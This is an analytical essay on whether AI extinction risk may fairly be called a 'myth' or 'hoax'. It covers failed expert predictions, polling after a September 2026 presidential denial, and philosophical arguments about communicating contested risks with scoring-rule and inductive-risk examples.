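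Comparisons with household electricity or almond milk are accurate but don't help a town decide whether to accept a data centre. Suppose a town uses 1 million gallons a day and a new data centre evaporates another 500,000. The town's demand rises by half, even though national consumption hardly changes. The Aula Fellowship's *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics* (2026) makes this point in response to the claim that evaporated water rains back down, noting that it usually falls in another watershed. The fellowship also warns that building in drought-prone regions can lower water tables and leave farms short. It pairs each "claim" with a "nuance" instead of a "fact", which suits a statement that is true globally but misleading locally. The title of Caswell's *AI Data Centers Are Draining Towns Dry — Sort Of* (2026) is similarly qualified.

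A fact-checker could check the claim that AI uses all our water, a figure for how much one query uses, or the records of a particular site. But whether AI uses too much water depends on what else people could do with the water, so "myth" is the wrong word for one side of that argument.

### Which verdicts has AI overtaken?

Predictions about what AI can't do are also easier to check than predictions of extinction, because a single demonstration can refute them. The table compares some older verdicts with the situation in late 2026. The Pinker examples come from Alexander, who was trying to embarrass him and had no reason to include Pinker's successes.

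| Verdict | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2021: language models are not the right route to general or trustworthy AI | Doubtful on ability, because language models are the basis of the most capable AI; still arguable on trustworthiness |
| Marcus, 2021: the problem of toxic output is "never going to be solved" | Not refuted |
| Pinker, 2022: larger models would probably not overcome failures such as adding one trophy to two | Overtaken by GPT-4 |
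| Pinker, 2023: "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Overtaken in spirit, though "exponentially" depends on the measure |
| Noema, 2023: no fully automated economy for the foreseeable future | Still holds |
| Future of Life Institute: most people who worry about superhuman AI expect it to be decades away | Out of date |

Marcus gave his verdicts in *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a Carnegie Council interview in which he urged people to stop putting all their attention on language models. Since then, the models have gone from failing at sums to doing original mathematics. Alexander says that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's example in 2023 was that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon,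 but current models can do this.

The Future of Life Institute called it a myth that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. That may have been a fair correction at the time, but it is now misleading, because Coxon and Hubinger worry about the next few years. A correction about what people believe goes out of date when they change their minds, and old lists of myths stay online.

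Experts have underestimated other technologies too. The institute notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. In 1956 the British Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge". A spacecraft flew past Venus six years later, although no person has visited another planet.

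None of this shows that AI will cause a catastrophe. Pinker's mistakes about arithmetic are a reason to discount his claims about the limits of AI, but a model can solve Navier–Stokes without any tendency to seize power. Since 2021, sceptical arguments based on what AI can't do have weakened much more than the argument that people will keep control.

### Warnings and promises that also failed

Optimists about AI progress have been wrong for longer. The Future of Life Institute quotes a forecast by the founders of AI research. They expected that ten people could make a significant advance in the summer of 1956 on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves, but the work took decades.

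Some warnings have also failed to come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Caution may still have been sensible, given how little experience there was to go on.

Other warnings are too vague to score. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, a 2023 news report, Marcus said that AI-driven market manipulation could lead to a false accusation against Russia and perhaps nuclear war. The absence of such a war doesn't disprove his warning, because he said only that it could happen, and a claim that it will never happen can't be confirmed either. He also said that elections would be "won by people who are better at spreading disinformation", which is hard to test because nobody knows who would have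 won otherwise.

*AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates. In November 2026, Pinker pointed out that 2027, the year its writers had called most likely, was about six weeks away. They had also given later median dates, and extinction doesn't come until mid-2030 in their scenario. If the events they predicted for 2027 don't happen that year, they will have been wrong about the most likely year, but their warning about extinction will still be untested.

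O'Connell has heard predictions of extinction for ten years, and humanity's survival so far is only slight evidence against them. Suppose one forecaster had given extinction a 10% chance over those ten years and another had given it no chance. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 100%, so survival favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. It is even weaker evidence against forecasters who expected the danger to come later.

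## What happened when AI extinction warnings were called a hoax?

In September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, days after AI researchers warned that the technology could kill everyone. Most Americans were still worried in the weeks that followed, including many who had voted for him. No one knows whether the label made them more worried, less worried or neither, because the public heard the warnings and the denials together and no experiment has tested the label on its own.

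### A week of warnings and a denial

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of 7 September. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligent AI that could improve itself, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". On 10 September Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and was worried instead about losing the AI race to China.

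Company leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slowing the development of advanced AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Trump replied on 14 September in a series of social media posts, which Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster*. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic and asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

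Calling a claim a myth implies that the people who believe it are mistaken, while calling it a hoax accuses the people who started it of lying. Trump therefore made both a forecast about robots and an accusation about motives, and either could be true without the other. Coxon could be sincere and wrong, or a company could exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real.

### The case that the panic was organised

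David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to Trump, made the accusation in more detail. Basu reports that Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) and linked it to the coming elections and to growing competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

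The mention of open-source AI gives Sacks an answer to Trump's question about the chief executives, since companies can gain from rules that burden their rivals more than them. But if the rules would cripple the companies that asked for them, as Trump implied, that would be a reason to think those companies' leaders are sincere.

Advocates do have funders and plan publicity. Messages or payments arranging Coxon's resignation would support Sacks's claim about that event. But people also coordinate to publicise things they believe, so proof of planning wouldn't show that the warning was dishonest, and even proof of dishonesty wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A plot in September 2026 also can't explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If Sacks replied that the network had been at work for years, he would still need to explain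 why researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median.

The public mostly did not share his suspicion. In a Politico poll described by Anadolu Agency, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This is surprising because in another September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

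### What Americans told pollsters

The Politico poll was under way when Trump posted. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, with 17% choosing "almost certain", 20% calling the risk significant and 26% calling it moderate. More people wanted to pause development (48%) than to continue it (31%).

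Other pollsters asked different questions and also found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

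The figure closest to the subject of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% may include people who think extinction is unlikely, since the question said only that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person who gives extinction a 1% chance can reasonably be concerned about it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

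Worry about AI was still high in October. In a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, and 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that even more voters, 84%, saw AI as a threat to American workers. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

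Trump's denial had not persuaded most of the country by early October. But these figures measure only how worried people were, and his posts could have moved opinion in either direction without changing which side had the majority.

Fear of extinction was also not new. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues, only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI that highly.

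### Before and after, where the wording matches

Quinnipiac asked twice whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives, which makes it possible to detect a change in opinion. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%.

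A 2-point difference is well within sampling error. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7 points (√(3.3² + 3.3²)), so the true change could have been from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3.

Reuters/Ipsos also found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference about 4.2 points, so this rise could be chance too. The results for both questions are also consistent with a true change of a point or two.

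Neither question mentions extinction, so people could have become more worried about it without changing their answers. A woman who expected AI to make her daily life worse by filling her inbox with junk would have said "more harm" in March, and she would have said the same in September even if Coxon had since convinced her that AI might also kill her.

The starting date also matters, because an early one can make the extinction warnings appear responsible for a rise that came before them. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The whole 9-point rise from there to September's 53% had happened by March 2026. Opinion seems to have been fairly steady for some months after that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of mostly the same people about AI's effect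 on the United States over the next ten years. In February and March, 42% expected a negative effect, and in June and July, 39% did.

Comparing answers to questions that only sound alike can be more misleading. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned "about AI", and in September 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The 7-point gap is not evidence that concern fell, because the March figure includes people who worried only about jobs, schools or fake videos.

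### Did the label divide the parties?

Trump's posts gave Republicans a non-technical reason to dismiss the warnings. Basu notes that Trump grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, all of which he had called hoaxes before. Supporters who had taken his word on those could take his word on this too, and opponents could reject the claim just as quickly.

Some surveys from before September show little difference between the parties. A July 2026 survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In late May, YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points between the parties on whether AI was advancing too quickly. Later polls include *Trump and AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big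 benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted from 18 to 21 September.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| March | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| May–June | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
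| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will affect the country negatively | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| 13–15 September | Anadolu Agency | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
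| October (published) | Associated Press | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The gap seems to have grown from 5 points to about 25 between the two questions about speed, mostly because fewer Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Trump may have persuaded part of his own party, but different organisations asked the questions in different words, which can change the answers considerably. When YouGov asked a similar question earlier in May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. A few weeks later, no party group was above 71% and two were below it, so the overall figure must have been lower, although nobody had yet called the warnings a hoax.

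The 24-point gap on "very serious" risks is also weaker evidence than it looks. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, but that 21-point gap shrank to 11 points once people who were "somewhat concerned" were included. Counting only the strongest answer will usually show a wider partisan gap than combining it with milder answers, regardless of what the president has posted.

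Republicans' loyalty to Trump also did not fully extend to his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. By October, 61% of Republican voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported stricter regulation of AI. Many of them may never have heard the hoax claim, or may not have applied it to the rules they wanted.

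### Why the polls cannot reveal a backfire

To tell whether the hoax label backfired in September 2026, a researcher would have to compare people who heard only the warnings with similar people who also heard them called a hoax. Each theory of how the label affects people predicts a different result.

| What the label does | People who heard both, compared with those who heard only the warnings |
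|---|---|
| It persuades | Less worried |
| It backfires | More worried |
| It divides | Trump's supporters less worried, his opponents more worried, and the average almost unchanged |
| It damages trust | Perhaps equally worried, but less trusting of Trump or of the people who gave the warnings |
| It does nothing | The same on every measure |

If opponents became more worried because they were defending their politics, that would be worldview backfire, which researchers have rarely reproduced in experiments. They might also have a sensible reason to worry more. Someone who thinks AI needs careful regulation and learns that the president considers the danger imaginary has evidence that the government is less likely to prevent an accident.

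National polls can't show which of these theories is right, because the warnings were changing opinion too. If the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the warnings might have raised worry by 8 points while the hoax label lowered it by 5, which would mean the label persuaded people. Or the warnings might have raised worry by 1 point and the label by another 2, which would be a backfire. The poll result would be 39% in both cases. An unchanged figure, like Quinnipiac's, doesn't settle the question either, because two opposite effects can cancel out.

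News coverage made the effect of Trump's response harder to isolate. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and much of that coverage probably included his response. The remaining 31% are a poor comparison group because people who avoid the news differ from people who follow it in many other ways.

Asking people whether they had heard the word "hoax" would not solve this, because they were not randomly assigned to hear it. Trump's followers probably saw the posts directly, while many of his critics probably saw them in articles that disputed them. If his followers turned out to be less worried, the cause could be the label, everything else they read, or the opinions they already held in August.

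The Politico poll comes closest to a natural experiment because it began the day before the posts. Public First could compare people who answered on 13 September with those who answered on the 15th. The comparison would be worth making, but it could support only a cautious conclusion because people who answer on the first day may differ from those who answer on the third, and Trump had already dismissed the danger on the 10th.

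### What experiments have tested

No published experiment has tested the effect of telling people that AI extinction is a myth or a hoax, and none seems to have tested the effect of telling them that AI experts disagree about it. Researchers have tested the effects of the warnings themselves.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does now or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more. This is good evidence against the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts the public, but the experiments didn't measure how legislators or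 newspaper editors divide their time.

The result also makes the September polls harder to interpret. If reading a few headlines raises concern about catastrophe, a week of frightening news should too, so worry should have risen after 14 September even if Trump's posts had no effect.

Researchers surveyed people before and after an event about AI risk at Harvard University in March 2026, so they could at least compare each audience's starting point with its later answers. But the people who chose to attend were far more worried than AI researchers to begin with, so regression to the mean alone could have lowered their estimates. Their reactions are also a poor guide to how someone who has barely thought about the subject would react. And because everyone attended the same event, the survey cannot isolate the effect of any one message.

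Field's experiment randomly assigned people to different texts, but none of the texts was a rebuttal. Michael Wood's test of the phrase "conspiracy theory", which found that the phrase did not reduce belief, is closer to Trump's use of "sick conspiracy". However, Wood's participants did not hear the phrase from a president, and a label may work differently when it comes from a politician people already love or hate.

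A direct test would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same warning, and researchers would randomly assign some people to also read a reply. One reply would call the warning a hoax, another would give reasons for doubting it without a label, and a third would explain that experts disagree. Participants would give a numerical estimate of the risk before and after, and rate their trust in both the people who gave the warning and the people who replied. Researchers could vary whether the reply came from Trump or a scientist to separate the effect of the word "hoax" from the effect of the speaker.

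The main obstacle is size. Suppose that about half of the people who read only the warning end up worried, and that the hoax label changes this share by 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs roughly

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the share who are worried. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.03, that is about 4,400 people per group, or nearly 18,000 for the warning alone and the three replies. Finding out whether the label affects Republicans and Democrats differently would take considerably more.

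## Is it ever right to call a contested risk a myth?

It is rarely right to call a contested risk a myth, even when the risk is small. The label can calm people who are far too frightened and discourage them from supporting drastic precautions. But a writer can usually do this by saying that the risk is small and explaining why, without claiming to know that it is zero.

### The case for a plain verdict

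Decision-makers need advice they can use. A legislator with ten minutes to read about AI can do more with "this won't happen" than with a page of conflicting probabilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts owe decision-makers candor about what they don't know, but concedes that expert knowledge can do harm if it is "so hesitant that other, overstated claims push it aside". If one guest on a television programme says "perhaps 5%, though estimates vary" and another says that extinction is certain, viewers may well remember only the second. A guest who called extinction a myth would at least be as memorable as the one who called it certain.

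Anyone who admits that experts disagree may also help people who want to exploit the disagreement. *Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) describes how climate deniers promote dissenting scientists to undermine trust in the rest. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) notes that companies may inject uncertainty into debates about their products to paralyse public policy. But the best-known campaigns, over tobacco and climate change, cast doubt on dangers that scientists had already established. When a danger really is contested, a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits more if experts call it a myth than if they call it disputed. The fear of helping such campaigns is a better reason to say "myth" when the danger is invented, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, but those questions are settled.

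Another argument for calling a risk a myth is that it distracts from more pressing problems. Nobody can prove that an imagined catastrophe is impossible, so a legislator who prepared for every disaster with a non-zero probability would have no time left for fraud or deepfakes. This is a good reason to ignore some risks, especially those whose likelihood nobody can estimate even roughly. But a legislator can decide that a risk is too improbable to spend money on without declaring it false. The danger of distraction may also be smaller than critics think, since the headline experiments described earlier found that reading about AI catastrophe did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

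### Can a falsehood teach people something true?

Lepoutre argues that experts are sometimes justified in saying things they know to be inaccurate if this improves the public's understanding. In the 1980s, scientists found unusually thin ozone above the Antarctic. A referee objected to the word "hole" in one paper's title because some ozone remained, and the researchers changed it to "decrease". But "hole" caught on with the public, helped by a NASA image that grouped the measurements into broad colour bands, which made the hole's edge look much sharper than it was. According to Lepoutre, the exaggeration helped people grasp a real threat, and governments soon agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

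Lepoutre defends "masking disagreement" in the same way. Suppose most members of a climate panel expect a similar rise in sea level, but one expects a very different figure. The dissenter might keep quiet so that the panel can announce a single position. Lepoutre thinks this can be justified when the subject is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and other people are spreading confusion. He also requires that the falsehood be expected to improve people's understanding more than it damages it.

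Someone who thinks fears of AI are exaggerated could argue that the subject meets all these conditions except perhaps the last. But in both of Lepoutre's examples, the exaggeration leads people to a true belief. The ozone layer was badly depleted, and the panel's estimate had strong support. On a contested risk, nobody knows which belief the public should hold. If the panel had been evenly split, its members would have hidden a disagreement that people needed to know about.

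### John's case against openness

Lepoutre builds on the work of the philosopher Stephen John, who argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. According to Figdor, John reasons that people who learn from scientific institutions rely on two assumptions: that they should accept a claim if it meets scientific standards, and that the institutions work well enough that the claims they announce do meet those standards.

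Openness can undermine the second assumption when people misunderstand how science works. For example, many people think good scientists are never stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before there is enough evidence for it. If these people see scientists being stubborn, they may wrongly conclude that the results are unsound.

John's main example is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, when climate scientists' emails became public. In one, a scientist wrote about using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) says in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like fraud, but that many people read them as evidence of it.

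John concludes that experts should sometimes "well-lead" their audience, which means guiding people to a true belief by glossing over complications or overstating precision. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf near the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers overestimate the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and come to help.

Moore replies that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it. It also depends on the audience already trusting the experts, and if people were suspicious to begin with, discovering it will make matters worse. Readers can easily catch a writer who calls AI extinction a myth, because they can look up researchers who disagree.

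Moore adds that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as elected representatives, journalists and campaign groups, who have time to look into a subject for them. During the AIDS crisis, the activist group ACT-UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and Moore thinks such challenges can improve science. Proxies have less reason to investigate a question if experts present it as settled.

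Figdor objects that John takes people's deference to science for granted. People now choose between scientific institutions and many rivals, and openness is one way for scientists to earn back the respect they have lost. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* and calls him an "epistemic paternalist", someone who would manage other people's beliefs for their own good.

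Even if John is right about climate science, his argument does not extend to contested risks. In climate science, the speaker knows the danger is real. Someone who calls AI extinction a myth is denying a danger for which there is some evidence, while knowing that experts disagree about what that evidence shows.

John also forbids "wishful speaking", which *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) treats as a form of deceit. Figdor explains it as putting forward claims that are not well established in order to achieve something other than knowledge. An executive who called extinction a myth to reassure investors would be doing this, as would a campaigner who tried to attract donations by calling extinction certain. Figdor thinks wishful speaking and the shepherd's lie are wrong for the same reason, which is that the speaker treats the listeners' beliefs as tools.

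### How wrong is 0% if the best estimate is 5%?

Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, propose a different standard for scientists who advise policymakers. Scientists should say whatever they expect will make the listener's degrees of belief most accurate, even if that means simplifying. To apply this standard to the myth label, suppose the best available estimate of a catastrophe's probability is 5%. A *scoring rule*, such as the commonly used Brier or logarithmic rule, penalizes a forecaster based on the probability she stated and what then happened.

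Under the *Brier rule*, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 5% receives a penalty of 0.95², or 0.9025, if the catastrophe happens and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't. Since the chance of catastrophe is 5%, her expected penalty is

0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475.

This is the lowest possible expected penalty. Someone who says 0% expects a penalty of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is 0.0025 more. Someone who says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, which is 0.2025 more. The excess is always the squared difference between the stated probability and 5%.

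Under the *logarithmic rule*, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For someone who states a probability of *q*, the expected excess is

0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ *q*) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ (1 − *q*)).

This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. Someone who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the catastrophe happens, so her expected penalty is infinite too.

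| Listener's belief | Excess Brier penalty | Excess logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2025 | 0.495 |

Under the Brier rule, a myth article that moves a frightened reader from 50% to 0% greatly improves her accuracy, and it improves the accuracy of anyone who starts above 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same article leads to an infinite penalty. That penalty reflects a real problem with certainty, because evidence can't correct it. New evidence multiplies a person's odds, and odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

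But few readers who say "0%" are that certain. A reader whose estimate ends up at 0.1% scores better under either rule than one who stays at 50%. Her estimate would have to fall to about one in a million before the logarithmic penalty was as large as it is at 50%. Accuracy is therefore a respectable reason for calling the risk a myth if the audience is badly frightened.

The weakness of this argument is that readers start from different beliefs. Blessenohl and Sarikaya have in mind a scientist who advises a policymaker and can adapt what she says to that listener. A myth article has thousands of readers, and if it lowers one reader's estimate of the risk from 50% to 0.1%, it will also lower another's from 5% to 0.1%. If the writer instead said that the best estimate was 5%, and both readers believed it, the first reader's estimate would become more accurate and the second's would not change.

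### When does a wrong belief lead to a wrong decision?

Scoring rules measure how accurate people's beliefs are, but not what people will do with them. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a precaution would prevent it completely. At a probability of 5%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 5 units.

If the precaution costs 1 unit, or 1% of the loss, it is worth taking at a 5% risk, with an expected gain of 4 units. A reader who believes the risk is 0% or 0.1% will refuse it and forgo that gain, since she expects to save at most a tenth of a unit. If the precaution costs 20 units, it isn't worth taking at 5% or at 0%, so the myth label doesn't harm the decision. But a reader who believes the risk is 50% expects to save 50 units and will pay the 20, for an expected waste of 15 units if the risk is 5%.

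The damage therefore depends on which decision people face. A reader who puts the risk at 0% misjudges only precautions that cost less than 5% of the loss, while one who puts it at 50% misjudges only those that cost between 5% and 50% of the loss. Calling the risk a myth could lead people to the wrong answer about whether to fund some inexpensive safety research, but exaggerating the risk could do more harm when they are deciding whether to give up an enormously valuable technology.

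The cost-benefit rule described earlier also depends on how effective the precaution is. If the precaution costing 1 unit removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save an expected half a unit at a 5% probability of harm, so it would not be worth taking.

### How much evidence does "myth" require?

The same reasoning applies to how sure someone should be before calling a claim false. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists need stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

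Suppose that a regulator has to call a substance either safe or dangerous, and that there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. If the worst it could do is cause mild headaches, wrongly calling it safe might be about as harmful as wrongly calling it dangerous. The regulator should then call it safe as long as the chance of danger is below 50%. But if the substance could kill people, wrongly calling it safe might do 99 times as much harm. Calling it safe would then be the better choice only if the chance of danger was below

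1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%.

The evidence is the same in both cases, but it is good enough only for the first.

Wrongly calling an extinction risk a myth could likewise do enormous harm if it led people to drop useful precautions, so a writer should need very strong evidence before calling such a risk a myth. Inductive risk also applies to warnings. If false alarms led governments to abandon a technology that would have saved many lives, people who give warnings would need stronger evidence too.

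According to Blessenohl and Sarikaya, the philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid such value judgements by stating their uncertainty. A regulator who says "there is a 5% chance that this is dangerous" leaves others to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Blessenohl and Sarikaya object that this does not always inform people. People interpret words such as "unlikely" as different probabilities depending on how good or bad the event would be. One study also found that policymakers tended to ignore information about how much estimates varied.

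But Blessenohl and Sarikaya also oppose letting scientists choose their words according to which policies they want. Officials need scientific advice, so scientists who did this would gain influence over policy that nobody voted to give them. Scientists' political views also differ from the public's. In one American survey, 81% of scientists identified with or leaned towards the Democratic Party, compared with 52% of the public.

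This objection applies to the myth label. A writer who privately puts the chance of extinction at 2% and calls it a myth has decided that 2% is low enough to ignore. Some readers would agree, but others would consider 2% alarmingly high, and they cannot object to a judgement they don't know the writer has made.

### When nobody can supply a number

It is tempting to leave out risks that have no agreed probability. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, examine the incomplete sea-level projections in the Fourth Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* explains that scientists can project sea-level rise by considering how warming oceans expand, mountain glaciers melt and ice sheets disintegrate. The fate of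 the ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica was so uncertain that the IPCC's figures did not fully account for it. Keohane and colleagues warn that some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result.

They propose five principles for communicating under uncertainty: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how experts reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. They consider some of these important in themselves and others useful only as means, so experts may sometimes have to trade some of one for more of another. The sea-level figures show how precision can conflict with the rest. A narrow range that leaves out the ice sheets looks more precise than a wide one that includes them, but it is less useful to a town planning a sea wall.

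Calling an ill-defined risk a myth takes this error further. Readers could still learn from the IPCC's figures that the sea would rise, but a writer who dismisses AI extinction because nobody can calculate its probability treats an unknown number as zero.

### Choosing between rival experts

Readers who learn that experts disagree still have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a lay person can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other when she can't judge the subject herself. He discusses five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation, their interests and biases, and their past record.

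Arguments can help even someone who cannot follow them fully. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a less reliable sign, because a skilled debater can produce them without much knowledge.

Counting experts can also mislead. Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Extra experts add evidence only if they might have noticed a mistake that the first one missed.

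Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether a danger is real, and each expert is four times as likely to dismiss a danger when it is false as when it is real. If three experts reach their views independently and all dismiss the danger, the odds that it is false rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of them are repeating the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Agreement is weaker evidence when the views aren't independent, whether it is among sceptics who quote one another or worried researchers who learned their worries from the same few people.

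Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of which ones to trust. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something that other people don't. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. Readers can check what rival experts predicted about nearer events, such as what AI would be able to do by a certain date, but being right about these doesn't guarantee good judgement about extinction.

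A writer who calls extinction risk a myth withholds most of this evidence from readers. They don't see the other side's arguments or learn how many experts hold its view, so they can't ask whether those experts are independent or what they have predicted before. They can consider only the writer's credentials, interests and record. A long article that explains the opposing case before rejecting it does much less damage, even if "myth" appears in the headline. One-line lists of myths and facts do the most damage, because a reader may not realise that experts disagree.

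*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that lay people can reliably reach better-justified judgements when experts conflict. If that is right, a myth-buster might argue that lay people are better off with a verdict than with a choice they can't make well. But the myth-buster is one of the rival experts, or is repeating one of them. To accept the verdict reasonably, lay people would need some reason to trust that expert over the others, so they would still face the choice that the myth-buster says they can't make well.

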